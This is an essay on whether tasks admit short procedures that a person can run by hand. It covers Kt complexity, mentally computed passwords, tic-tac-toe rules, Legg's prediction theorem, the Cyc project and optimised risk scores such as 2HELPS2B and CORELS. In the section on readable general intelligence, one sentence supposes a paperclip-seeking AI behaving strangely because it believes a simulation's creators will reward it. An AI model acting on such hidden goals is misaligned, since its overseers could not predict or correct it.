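The logarithm reflects the time needed to search for the program. A search can run every possible program side by side, giving each one half as much time for every extra bit of length. A 20-bit program then gets about one step in 2²⁰. If it needs *t* steps to finish, the search takes about 2²⁰ × *t* steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that is 20 + log₂ *t*. So Kt measures how long such a search would take to find the output. Levin showed that trying candidates in order of increasing Kt is, up to a constant factor, the fastest way to solve any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

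An invented example shows how the numbers come out. Two charities each ask applicants for a grant the same ten yes-or-no questions, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. The first charity gives a grant to anyone with at least three yeses. The second once tossed a coin for each of the 1,024 cases and printed the results in a table. In each case *x* is the full list of 1,024 decisions. (Using a single applicant's decision would be pointless, because the shortest program would just print "yes" or "no".)

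- For the rule, assume a program of 25 characters at 8 bits each, which is 200 bits. At 16 steps per case it takes 16,384 steps, or 2¹⁴, which adds 14. The total is 214.
- For the table, the program has to contain all 1,024 decisions. Assume another 40 bits for the instruction to copy them out, and two steps per decision, which makes 2,048 steps, or 2¹¹. The total is 1,024 + 40 + 11 = 1,075.

Both totals are upper limits, since somebody might find a program with a lower total. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) notes that any output has a limit like the table's, because a program can always contain the whole output. The table's total almost certainly can't be lowered much. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ programs are shorter than 1,014 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables have a program that short.

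Kt is much lower for the rule than for the table, which seems right. But it is a poor guide to human effort, mainly because running time hardly affects it. If every decision under the rule took 1,024 times as long, Kt would rise only from 214 to 224, while a person's ten seconds of work could become nearly three hours. Even 10¹²⁰ steps would add only about 400 bits, as much as 50 characters of text. Similarly, if the training examples come from a short rule, a network that took 10¹⁵ steps to train has a Kt only about 50 bits above the length of its training recipe.

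Kt also can't reflect whether people may keep the text in front of them. With the printed table on the desk, a clerk at the second charity can find an applicant's row in a few seconds, perhaps faster than a clerk at the first can count yeses. Without the table, the second clerk can't run the procedure, while the first needs to remember only the number three.

The Kt of a short rule also depends on the programming language. Levin's definition fixes Kt only up to an added constant, which makes no difference to theorems about very long strings. But one language might have a command for counting yeses where another needs several lines, and that difference could easily be larger than the Kt of the charity's rule.

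Finally, Kt is a property of the output, not of any procedure someone has written down. The program that attains the minimum might be one that nobody has found, or one that nobody could read. The commenter had made this point about Kolmogorov complexity, saying that something may be very compressible and still too hard to compress in the time people have. Kt is better in principle because it is computable and Kolmogorov complexity is not, as *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* notes. If an output has a Kt of 214, the program that attains it must stop within 2²¹⁴ steps, so a search could in theory try everything, but no computer could finish it.

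Length and running time need separate limits. Someone might have an afternoon to learn a procedure but only one minute to run it, and a very short text doesn't extend that minute. Weighting time more heavily in a combined score, or adding a term for memory, wouldn't solve this. Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, used the term "human window" for the range between procedures too big to store and those too slow to run.

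### Counting the steps in a person's head

In *The Complexity of Human Computation*, Blum and Vempala (2017) count the steps taken by a person rather than a computer. They wanted people to be able to work out passwords in their heads instead of remembering them. The user memorises one secret key and a public procedure, then applies them to a website's name to get that site's password.

In Blum and Vempala's model, a person calculates without paper, using two memories. Long-term memory is practically unlimited and fairly quick to read, but writing to it is slow and its contents need rehearsal at longer and longer intervals. Short-term memory is fast but holds only two or three items, such as a digit, a letter or a place in a word. Blum and Vempala found that people could use only that many while calculating, though psychologists often put the capacity at about seven. In an earlier version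 of the model, an item also fades if the person doesn't use it within two or three operations. The person reads the input from left to right and can go back to the start, but can't step back one letter at a time.

Blum and Vempala insist on an exact number of steps, give or take a small constant, because growth rates can mislead when inputs are short. Computer scientists usually compare procedures by how fast the work grows as inputs get longer. By that measure, a procedure that takes 10^(*x*/10) steps on an input of length *x* is far worse than one that takes 10(*x* + 10). But people working in their heads may never see an input longer than 25, and at that length the first takes about 316 steps and the second 350. Similarly, a person can check whether 91 is prime more easily by trying small divisors than by using the methods that computer scientists consider efficient.

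They keep two totals. The processing cost is the number of reads from long-term memory plus the number of reads and writes in short-term memory during one run. The preparation cost covers learning the procedure and memorising the key. These are the main rules:

| Operation | Cost |
|---|---|
| *While running the procedure* | |
| Go to an item in long-term memory | 1 |
| Move one place to the right in a word or list, or jump to its start or end | 1 |
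| Look something up in a memorised map, such as letters to digits | 1 |
| Add, multiply or compare two single digits | The number of digits this produces: 1 for 4 + 3, and 2 for 4 + 9 |
| *While preparing* | |
| Memorise a list in order | 1 per item: 26 for the alphabet |
| Memorise a map | 1 for each item on either side: 52 for the radio alphabet (A to Alfa, B to Bravo) |
| Toss a *k*-sided die to choose part of the key | log₂ *k* |
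| Learn the procedure | The length of its description, plus enough worked examples to use every instruction |

The amount of processing is easy to convert into time. A later version, *The complexity of human computation via a concrete model* (Blum and Vempala, 2020), estimates that a typical operation takes between a third of a second and a second. *Towards Human Computable Passwords* (2014) uses a coarser count of additions, recalls and table look-ups. It predicted nine seconds for one calculation, which its main author did in 7.5.

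The preparation cost predicts study time much less well. Memorising the Gettysburg Address has a preparation cost of 272, one for each word, and schoolchildren regularly do it. Memorising Morse code has a preparation cost of 108 and typically takes days or weeks. Blum and Vempala acknowledge that their measure leaves out meaning, rhyme and melody, all of which make memorising much easier. They also give a case in which slightly longer instructions are quicker to learn because they save a lot of memorising. Someone who needs two random maps from letters to digits can learn them separately, but it is easier to memorise one map from letters to two-digit numbers and read off the first or second digit.

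Perhaps for this reason, Blum and Vempala also set time limits. For a password method, a person may spend at most ten minutes learning the procedure and at most two hours memorising the key, including all later rehearsal in each case. Working out one password may take at most one minute.

### When two easy procedures don't combine

A computer can feed the output of one fast procedure into another and still finish quickly, but a person in Blum and Vempala's model may not be able to, because the person may have nowhere to keep the first result while running the second procedure. For example, one of Blum and Vempala's methods turns a short string of digits into a longer string that looks random. A computer could run the method again on its own output to get a still longer string. A person can say the digits aloud while working them out, but can't hold twenty or more of them in mind as the input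 for a second run.

Blum and Vempala (2015), in *Publishable Humanly Usable Secure Password Creation Schemas*, proved a related limit. A person who can read a ten-digit number only from left to right, and can hold two digits in mind, needs at least five passes to give the digits in reverse order, while a person who can hold all ten needs only one.

Both difficulties largely disappear if the person has a pencil. In Blum and Vempala's extension of the model, the user may write but not erase, and can run the random-digit method again on what they have written. White-box algorithms allow pencil and paper, so their parts combine more easily. The work for each part still adds to the total, as it does with Filan's one-hour pieces.

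### A password for "amazon"

Samadi, Vempala and Kalai (2018), in *Usability of Humanly Computable Passwords*, tested a password method based on three words. The key consists of three words that together contain at least 15 different letters ("adjust flight computer" in their example), a spare letter called the wild card (x), and a short string that satisfies websites' rules about capitals, digits and symbols (B7!).

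To get a password, take each letter of the website's name in turn. Find where it first appears in the three words and write down the next consonant after it. If it doesn't appear, write the wild card. At the end, add the string. (If no consonant follows, go back to the first consonant of the first word.) For "amazon":

- a is the first letter of "adjust", and the next consonant is d
- m is in "computer", and the next consonant is p
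- a gives d again
- z is in none of the words, so it gives x
- o is in "computer", and the next consonant is m
- n is in none of the words, so it gives x

The letters are dpdxmx, and the password is dpdxmxB7!.

Someone who has practised until they can recall each letter's replacement immediately needs 20 steps to produce the password. Recalling the website's name takes 1 step. Each of the six letters takes 2 steps, one to produce its replacement and one to move on, which makes 12. Recalling the string takes 1 step, and its three characters take 2 each, which makes 6. Samadi and colleagues' formula gives 19 because it omits one of the two recalls in their own list of steps. At a third of a second to a second per step, the password should take between 7 and 20 seconds.

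A beginner has to search the three words, which have 20 letters in total. Searching from the start each time, they read 2 letters for each a, 16 for m, 15 for o, and 20 each for z and n. They read 75 letters in all, while the practised user makes six look-ups. If each letter read counts as a step, the total rises from 20 steps to 89, which take between 30 and 89 seconds. Both people follow the same written procedure, so anyone setting a limit on steps has to state how much practice it assumes. Blum and Vempala's figure for the work their original version of this method requires likewise applies only after enough practice. One of them timed it on 11 names and took 17 seconds for "amazon", 6 for "CMU" and 35 for "wellfargo".

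### What happened when other people tried it

Samadi and colleagues recruited people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They assigned 34 people to the three-word method and 32 to a method with a memorised map, which pairs each of the first 20 letters of the alphabet with its own randomly chosen consonant. To help people remember the map, the researchers had them think of a word for each pair, such as "aqua" for a and q.

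The participants watched short videos, chose a key and practised on 15 made-up website names. Over the following month the researchers tested them six more times, at intervals that roughly doubled, using four names each time. Participants had three tries at each password. They could press a button to see their key without penalty, because the researchers expected that some would otherwise secretly write it down.

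| | Three words | Memorised map |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to learn the method and the key | 11 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Median time per character | 3.2 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| Correct within three tries | 91% | 98% |
| Still taking part after a month | 14 of 34 | 12 of 32 |
| Never looked at the key in the last test | 42% | 25% |

People learned both methods well within Blum and Vempala's limits. At 3.2 seconds per character, the nine characters of dpdxmxB7! take about 29 seconds, which is slower than the step count suggests for practised users but still under a minute. Both methods have the same step count, but people using the three-word method failed more than four times as often, so a limit on errors is needed as well as a limit on steps.

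The success rates are probably somewhat too high. About 60% of the participants dropped out during the month, and people who found the task hard may have been more likely to leave. Most of those who stayed pressed a button to see their key at least once in the last test. The rates fall to 18% for the three-word method and 9% for the memorised map if success requires finishing the study and not pressing the button in the last test. Samadi and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because some people must have left for unrelated reasons or pressed the button without needing to.

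How much the button matters depends on what someone wants to know. Barnett's test takes away the study material, so people who looked at their key would fail it. If users may keep the text, as they usually can with a medical chart or a tax form, looking at it is part of running the procedure, and the relevant figures are 91% and 98%.

### Five limits to fix in advance

Anyone looking for a white-box algorithm should set the following limits first, because it is tempting to relax a limit to fit a procedure one has already found. For example, suppose volunteers at a clinic need a rule for deciding which patients a doctor should see first.

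- *Length.* Set a maximum number of words for the full statement, and count every entry in every table. Also decide which operations, such as division, the reader already knows. The clinic might allow 500 words.
- *Study time.* Set this in minutes, because neither the length of the text nor the number of items to memorise predicts it well. It should include worked examples and practice. The volunteers might get half an hour.
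- *Paper.* Decide whether users may write things down, and whether they may keep the statement itself. The charity's table of coin tosses is easy to use with the page in hand and useless without it. The volunteers could have both the page and a pencil.
- *Steps per input.* Define a step and set a limit for the slowest input, not only the average one. When the larger number is about a million, Euclid's algorithm takes about a dozen divisions on average, but 832,040 and 514,229 take 28. The clinic might allow 40 steps, each a look-up, a comparison or an addition of small numbers, for someone who has done ten practice cases.
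- *Errors.* Decide how often users may get a different answer from the one the procedure gives, and whether they get another try. Samadi's participants had three tries because a website rejects a wrong password, but nobody tells a volunteer that they have added up the points wrongly. The clinic might accept two wrong answers in a hundred on the first try. If the procedure is meant to describe a trained network, it needs another limit for how often the two may disagree even when the user makes no mistakes. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* discusses networks whose predictions matched a simple decision tree in about 85–90% of test cases. A commenter asked what people should do if something goes wrong in one of the other 10–15%, and Barnett had no good answer.

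## Judging whether a task has a white-box algorithm

A task may have no procedure that meets the limits set for it. Searching for a short procedure can take months, so it is worth first estimating whether one exists. Counting the situations the procedure has to cover, which is the obvious method, can give a badly wrong estimate.

### Noughts and crosses

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has 5,478 possible board positions, and the game is unfinished in 4,520 of them. A table with a good move for each unfinished position would fill about 90 pages at 50 entries to a page. Merging positions that are rotations or mirror images of each other leaves 627 entries, or 13 pages, but players then have to rotate or reflect the board in their heads to find the right entry.

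Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, used a much shorter statement in a program of 1972. On each turn, make the first move on this list that is available:

1. Win. If you have two in a row and the third square is empty, take it.
2. Block. If your opponent has two in a row and the third square is empty, take it.
3. Fork. Take a square that gives you two ways to win at once.
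4. Stop a fork. If your opponent could fork next turn from only one square, take it. If from several, stop them all with a move that also gives you two in a row. If no move does that, make two in a row anyway, so that your opponent has to block, but not where blocking would give them a fork.
5. Take the centre.
6. If your opponent has a corner, take the opposite one.
7. Take any corner.
8. Take any side square.

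The list has fewer than 150 words, and a player who follows it never loses. In this example, the squares are numbered 1 to 9, row by row from the top left. X has corners 1 and 9, O has the centre, and it is O's turn.

- Rule 1: O has only one mark, so O can't win yet.
- Rule 2: X's two corners are in line, but O is already between them.
- Rule 3: O can't fork with only one mark on the board.
- Rule 4: X could fork at 3 or 7, and no move stops both and also makes two in a row. So O has to make two in a row anyway. If O takes 3, X blocks at 7, which is a fork. If O takes 2, X blocks at 8, which isn't. O takes 2.

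If both players keep following the list, the game is a draw. Rule 4 is long because of positions like this one, where a player who took an empty corner would lose.

Eight rules can cover thousands of tic-tac-toe positions because they refer to rows and forks, which many positions share. Psychologists reported in 1993 that young children's strategies for the game also consist of rules, which the children add one at a time.

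A bigger board doesn't always need longer instructions. On a five-by-five board, where a player needs five in a row to win, there are about 847 billion ways to fill the squares with X, O or nothing. But a player who only wants to avoid losing needs just one rule and a grid in which pairs of squares share a letter. Whenever the opponent takes a lettered square, the player takes the other square with the same letter.

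| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | B | D |
| E | F | G | G | H |
| I | F | * | J | I |
| E | K | K | J | H |
| D | L | C | L | A |

If that square is already taken, or the opponent takes the star, any move will do. Each of the 12 winning lines contains both squares of some pair, so the opponent can never complete a line. By contrast, Oren Patashnik showed in 1980 that the first player can always win on a four-by-four-by-four cube, which has only 64 cells, but the winning strategy is too complicated for most people to memorise and use.

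### Long to run or long to state

Arithmetic procedures are short to state and short to run. There are 10²⁰ pairs of numbers of up to ten digits, but adding any pair takes only a table of single-digit sums, a rule for carrying, and ten column additions.

Exhaustive search is easy to describe but takes a long time to run by hand. A person plays out every possible continuation, then works backwards, assuming that both players choose their best moves. Even noughts and crosses has 26,830 different games, counting rotations and reflections as the same game. At a minute each, they would take a person 56 eight-hour days. With Newell and Simon's list, a person can find equally safe moves in a minute or two. A task that seems to need a long search may therefore only need somebody to find a better procedure.

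Algorithms for recognising objects and answering everyday questions seem to need long statements, because these tasks depend on many facts. An average adult knows about 20,000 words. One line on each would fill 400 pages and still not describe how a cup looks from above or in poor light. Few of these facts follow from the others. Someone who knows that tyres are usually black still has to learn the colour of lemons.

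How easily people do a task is a poor guide to how long a written procedure for it would be. Most people recognise a friend's face at once but can't explain how they do it. Long division takes them longer, but they can write out the whole method.

Showing that a short procedure exists is usually easier than showing that none does. *Glass box learners want to be black box* (Wyeth, 2025) describes two ways to approach the best possible method, which are inventing better methods and proving that nothing better is possible. Newell and Simon's list shows that noughts and crosses has a short procedure, but nobody has proved that recognising objects has none. A low Kt would show that a task's answers have a short program, but in practice nobody can calculate Kt.

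A rough test is to write the best rule one can in an hour and try it on 100 random cases. Suppose someone does this for the plurals of 20,000 English nouns, and the rule gets 95 of the 100 right. If the five failures have nothing in common, like "children" and "mice", the full list probably has about 1,000 exceptions, and a complete rule would have to list each one. If all five are nouns ending in "y", one more line may fix them. If a 5% error rate is acceptable, the rule is already good enough.

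### Why no short procedure can learn everything

One might hope to avoid listing facts by writing a short program that learns whatever it needs. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved a limit on such programs. He studied predictors, programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next digit. A predictor can learn a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. Complexity here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in bits. Legg proved that if a predictor *p* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, then

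K(*p*) > *n* − *c*

Here K(*p*) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions as *p*, and *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *p* or *n*. So the predictor must be about as complex as the most complex sequences it is sure to learn.

The proof constructs a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. The first digit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses before it has read any digits, and each later digit is the opposite of what it guesses after reading all the earlier ones. For example, if a predictor first guesses 0 and afterwards guesses that the last digit will repeat, the sequence is 101010…. The predictor gets every digit wrong, although a child could continue the sequence.

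A program can print such a sequence using only the predictor and a short instruction to reverse each guess, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(*p*) + *c*. The predictor never learns this sequence, so if it can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, this one's complexity must be greater than *n*. Therefore K(*p*) + *c* is greater than *n*, as the theorem states.

The theorem holds even if the predictor has unlimited time and data. A 500-word procedure has about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits. So if the procedure is a predictor, there is some sequence with a complexity of at most about 24,000 bits that it will never learn.

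Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than *n* bits is enough. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side and copies one that has matched the sequence so far. Almost all its length is one number, the count of those programs that print for ever, which no general method can calculate. He also proved that above a certain complexity, probably around 1,000 bits, mathematicians working in a given formal system can't prove that any predictor has this power, even if it does.

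The theorem doesn't show that any particular task needs a long procedure. For every sequence a program can print, there is a predictor about as short as that program, and sometimes much shorter. For example, "always guess 0" is enough to learn a sequence of a million random digits followed by endless zeros.

Some single sequences do need long predictors, but those sequences are extremely slow to compute. Legg proved that one fixed, short predictor can learn any sequence whose first *n* digits some program can print in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, once *n* is large enough. After reading *n* digits, this predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. At the hundredth digit, that is more than 10⁶⁰ steps in total. So a short predictor exists for any sequence that people are likely to meet, but it is too slow to use, like exhaustive search in chess. If practical predictors have to be long,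 the reason is probably their limited time and data, which Legg's theorem doesn't consider.

*Solomonoff Induction* (2026), a chapter on universal prediction, argues more generally that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. Someone writing a procedure for one task can choose assumptions that suit that task.

### Could general intelligence be readable code?

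The largest dispute about what short procedures can do concerns general intelligence, the ability to do most of the intellectual work that people do. In a 2022 tweet, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, referred to the billions of "inscrutable" numbers in systems such as the language model GPT-3. He doubted that people could secure such a system against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. Some readers thought he meant that developers could have built AI from something more readable, though they weren't sure what he had in mind.

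Johannes Mayer, who had asked whether AI could be as readable as quicksort, proposed writing a general intelligence as an ordinary program, with components made of smaller components, until each piece was short enough to understand. He had talked to between 20 and 40 people working on AI alignment and found nobody trying this. He conceded that it might take too long, and that any member of the team could leave with code they understood. But he argued that neural networks and brains somehow build models of the world, so there must be instructions for doing it that a person could write down.

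In reply to Yudkowsky's tweet, Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, asked whether the source code of such a system would contain the fact that tyres are usually black. If so, it would also have to contain a vast number of other facts and their exceptions, such as that some tyres aren't black and muddy ones don't look black, which would make it far too long and complicated for anyone to understand. If not, the code must be a learning algorithm that discovers these facts. That algorithm might well be simple and readable, but the learning algorithm that produced GPT-3 was too, and the trained model is still hard to understand.

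Mayer agreed that people couldn't enter all the facts by hand, and wanted to write only the part that learns them.

### Cyc and thirty million rules

The best-known attempt to type the facts in is Cyc, which the American computer scientist Doug Lenat started in 1984. His team wrote everyday knowledge as logical statements from which a program could draw conclusions. Lenat (1995) gave examples that are too obvious to appear in an encyclopedia. People have to be awake to eat. They can usually see each other's noses, but not their hearts. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

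In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that. In the essay *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu puts the total after 40 years at 30 million rules (120 times Lenat's minimum), 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars. Liu found no evidence that Cyc had reached general intelligence. Its known commercial uses relied on standard methods that other companies also sell, and it never took part in public benchmarks.

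Others judged Cyc more kindly. In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that the people behind Cyc thought it was ready for commercial use. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World with Logic* (2023), Wolfram, who never managed to use Cyc himself, calls it "a magnificent experiment", though one that showed the limits of using logic alone.

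One advantage of Cyc over a neural network is that people can read every step of its reasoning and check where each piece of knowledge came from (Lenat and Marcus, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, 2023). Lenat and Marcus wanted to combine this kind of reasoning with language models, whose answers are plausible but not always correct. However, someone who can follow one chain of Cyc's reasoning still doesn't know the whole system. Reading its 30 million rules at ten seconds each would take about 42 years of full-time work, so Cyc as a whole is not a white-box algorithm.

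This is strong evidence against typing facts in by hand, but weaker evidence against storing knowledge in a readable form, since Lenat's staff might have failed because they lacked labour or used the wrong methods of reasoning. When somebody suggested that a much larger group of volunteers could write the facts, as with Wikipedia, Mayer thought it would still take too much effort.

### What a short learning algorithm turns into

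Wyeth thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but expects it to learn and change itself until the result looks like noise. Similarly, fairly simple code trains a language model that is extremely complicated. He adds that data nobody can compress any further always looks random. On this view, an elegant starting program doesn't make the finished system safe.

He also cites Legg's theorem, which shows that a predictor guaranteed to learn every sequence up to some complexity must itself be more complex as that limit rises. He applies it to trained language models because they can learn new patterns from their prompts. But a language model doesn't need that guarantee, so the theorem sets no minimum length for one. The comparison between the training code and the trained model is better evidence.

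*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), a pseudonymous essay, argues that any system that predicted human writing as well as GPT-4 would be hard to interpret at first, whatever its parts, because it would have to learn about everything people write about, real or imaginary. A commenter agreed that inherently readable alternatives were hopeless, but thought neural networks add difficulties of their own. One is superposition, in which a network uses the same units to represent several unrelated concepts.

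The most direct of several replies to Byrnes was that a system can learn its facts and still store them in an understandable format. People who expected hand-typed facts to fail could still have hoped for a learning algorithm that kept each concept in the same kind of record and used the records in known ways. Anyone could look up a record, even if there were a billion of them.

A comment on *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* describes a hypothetical version of ChatGPT written in clear, well-commented Python. It uses a chess engine to play chess, and a rhyme checker and a syllable counter to write poems. It also has a huge list of facts, including that penguins live in Antarctica. If someone changes that entry to Canada, penguins appear in its poems about Canada and vanish from those about Antarctica. When asked what the native Canadian diet used to be, it then replies that people probably ate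 penguin, though it knows of no documented cases.

The commenter accepted that people would take too long to write this by hand, and asked whether an algorithm could write it. Another commenter argued that interpretability research already assumes something like it exists. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* ends with optimism about interpreting networks. If researchers can turn a network into an explicit, readable program, it makes sense to wish developers had built that program in the first place. This is a fair point, but the program might still be enormous, and training a network first might be the only practical way to find it.

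Another answer was that only some parts of a system need to be readable. Many researchers used to assume that an AI system would keep its method of making decisions separate from its knowledge, and that this method would be short. People could then check the system's goals without having to read everything it knew. Language models don't divide up this way, because the same weights hold both. Even if they did, knowing a system's goals might not be enough to predict its behavior, which also depends on its beliefs. A system that wanted to make paperclips might behave very strangely if it came to believe it was in a simulation whose creators would reward it with real paperclips.

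Some people cared more about how developers build a system than about whether anyone can read it. Programmers who write their own code can make sure it contains no backdoor, a hidden way in for an attacker, but they would struggle to rule one out in a compiled program from the internet. Similarly, a learning method might guarantee certain properties of whatever it produces, even if nobody reads the result. That could make a system safer without making it a white-box algorithm.

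Byrnes is right that a system with an adult's everyday knowledge can't be stated in full briefly, because it contains too many facts. But a long statement can still have readable parts, as a telephone directory does. Nobody in these discussions named a system that stores its knowledge in this readable form and performs as well as a language model.

### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, meaning those that do well on new cases. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that humans can understand everything important to how such a network behaves, and in its weak form, that they can understand most of it. They offer no argument that the principle is true,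 but they think mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak form is.

They do argue that networks that generalise contain something to explain. A network trained on random data can memorise it, but has no pattern to apply to new cases. A network that does well on new cases must have picked up some regularity, which people can in principle state more briefly than the full list of cases. This suggests another test for anyone looking for a white-box algorithm, which is to train a network on half the cases and try it on the rest. For the charity that tossed coins, the network would do no better than chance. If a network does well on the other half, there is a pattern to find, but it may not fit on a page. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also note that a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand.

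The principle would be hard to defend if networks relied heavily on alien concepts, meaning concepts that affect what a network does but that nobody could ever translate into human terms. A concept that a network uses and people don't already have isn't necessarily alien, because people may be able to learn it with effort or a good explanation. A few unimportant alien concepts would do the principle little harm, but if most of a network's behaviour depended on them, even the weak form of the principle would be false.

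Researchers could test whether a pattern of activity matters by removing it and seeing whether the network gets worse at its task. Showing that nobody could ever understand the pattern is much harder, because each failed attempt might only mean that people need more time or a better explanation. The conjecture is also hard to refute because it covers only systems within some "explanatory complexity class". Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave it to others to define that class and to decide how to measure "most" of a network's behaviour.

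Even if the strong form of the conjecture is true, many tasks may have no white-box algorithm, because the conjecture applies to people who have as much time as they need, along with memory aids and other tools. Thirty million clear rules could therefore count as understandable, even though nobody could learn them in an afternoon.

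## Producing a short procedure from data or with an AI system

People typed in Cyc's thirty million rules one at a time. A computer can also produce a procedure, and whoever sets the task can require it to be short. The computer can search for the procedure below a fixed size that works best on past cases. These cases are usually records of what happened to people, but they can also be a neural network's outputs. It takes less computation to fit an ordinary statistical model to the cases and have a person round off its numbers. Since 2023, language models have also written procedures as program code, with a separate program testing each attempt.

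### Choosing the points

A scoring system gives small whole-number points for a few facts about a person, adds them up and turns the total into a risk with a table. Such systems have existed for nearly a century, and in some of them a panel of experts picked the points. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, had a computer pick them. Their method, RiskSLIM, searches for the points that make this sum as small as possible:

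average of log(1 + e^(−*ys*)) + *C* × (number of inputs used)

The average is over all past cases. For each case, *s* is the person's points plus a fixed starting number, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't. The predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), so *s* = 0 means 50% and *s* = 2 means 88%. A prediction of 50% has a loss of 0.69 whether or not the event happens. A prediction of 88% has a loss of 0.13 if the event happens and 2.13 if it doesn't, so the method avoids confident predictions that turn out wrong. The second term adds *C* for every input used, so an input stays only if it lowers the average loss by more than *C*. Users can also cap the number of inputs and restrict the points to a range such as −5 to 5.

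Whole numbers make the search hard. With 48 possible inputs, there are about 171 billion ways to choose five of them and give each one between −5 and 5 points. RiskSLIM avoids trying them all by splitting them into groups and calculating, for each group, a sum that no member could beat. If that sum is worse than the best found so far, it discards the whole group. When no groups are left, the best score found is provably the best of its kind on those cases. In tests on six data sets, with scores of up to five inputs, RiskSLIM completed the proof for two within 20 minutes. For the other four, it returned a score and a limit on how far any other could improve the sum, which ranged from 3.5% to 28%.

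A completed proof partly settles whether a task has a white-box algorithm. If the best five-input score is too inaccurate, there is no need to search the same data for a better one. A more informative input or a different kind of short procedure might still exist.

### One patient's risk of a seizure

Some seriously ill patients have seizures that cause no visible movement. Doctors detect these with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records electrical activity in the brain, but monitoring a patient for days is expensive. Struck, Ustun and colleagues used RiskSLIM to build a score for deciding which patients need this monitoring (*Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, 2017). They used 5,427 recordings from three hospitals and limited the score to at most six inputs. Its name, 2HELPS2B, is a reminder of the inputs.

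Suppose a woman is unconscious after a brain haemorrhage. She had a seizure some years ago. Her EEG shows a sharp wave that repeats over the left side of her brain about 1.5 times a second, and a few isolated spikes elsewhere.

| Finding | Points | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Brief bursts of fast, regular waves | 2 | 0 |
| Certain repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or on both sides independently | 1 | 1 |
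| An earlier seizure | 1 | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 | 1 |
| A pattern that repeats more than twice a second | 1 | 0 |
| Extra fast, rhythmic or sharp activity on top of a pattern | 1 | 0 |

Her total is 3, which the score's table converts to a 50% risk, so the doctor doesn't have to calculate powers of e. The table's percentages match the formula 1/(1 + e^(3 − score)), so each extra point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7.

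Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk*, tried the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres:

| Score | Predicted risk | Original patients who had seizures | New patients who had seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
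| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 84% | 93% |

The predictions are a little low for most of the new patients, but close enough to be useful. The study left out children, people whose EEG was done to predict recovery from cardiac arrest, and anyone monitored for less than 12 hours, so it doesn't show how well the score works for them.

A common measure of how well a score ranks people is the AUC, which here is the chance that a random patient who has a seizure scores higher than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC of 2HELPS2B was 0.819 in the original patients and 0.804 in the new ones. A statistical model with 21 inputs and unrounded weights reached 0.837 on the original data. In a thousand pairs of patients, each with one who has a seizure and one who doesn't, it would put about 18 more in the right order than 2HELPS2B does, but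 nobody could use it at the bedside without a computer.

The doctors then asked for an even shorter score, with no more than four inputs and several restrictions on which ones could appear together. RiskSLIM found a score that met these conditions and proved that none was better. Its AUC was 0.801, so the doctors could see how much predictive performance they would lose with the simpler score before deciding whether they wanted it.

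### A re-arrest rule beside COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It needs answers to more than 130 questions, and its vendor keeps the formula secret. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues looked for a short public rule that was as accurate as COMPAS. They used records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, and tried to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years.

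Their program, CORELS, produces rule lists. A person reads a rule list from the top and stops at the first rule that applies:

1. A man aged 18 to 20: yes.
2. Anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences: yes.
3. Anyone with more than three prior offences: yes.
4. Everyone else: no.

CORELS minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. The penalty per rule was 0.005 for this list, so to be worth adding, a rule had to correct about 31 mistakes among the 6,217 people used for fitting. The first matching rule determines the prediction, so later rules can't undo the mistakes of earlier ones. If the first two rules of a list already make too many mistakes, CORELS can discard every list that starts with them. On the test problems, it usually found the best list within seconds and proved it was the best within about ten minutes.

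Angelino and colleagues repeated the search on ten overlapping portions of the data and tested each list on the people left out. Seven searches gave this list or an equivalent one, and the other three gave a slightly longer list. On average, the lists predicted correctly for 66.5% of people, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS, a difference much smaller than the variation between tests. A shorter rule that used only age and prior offences did about as well.

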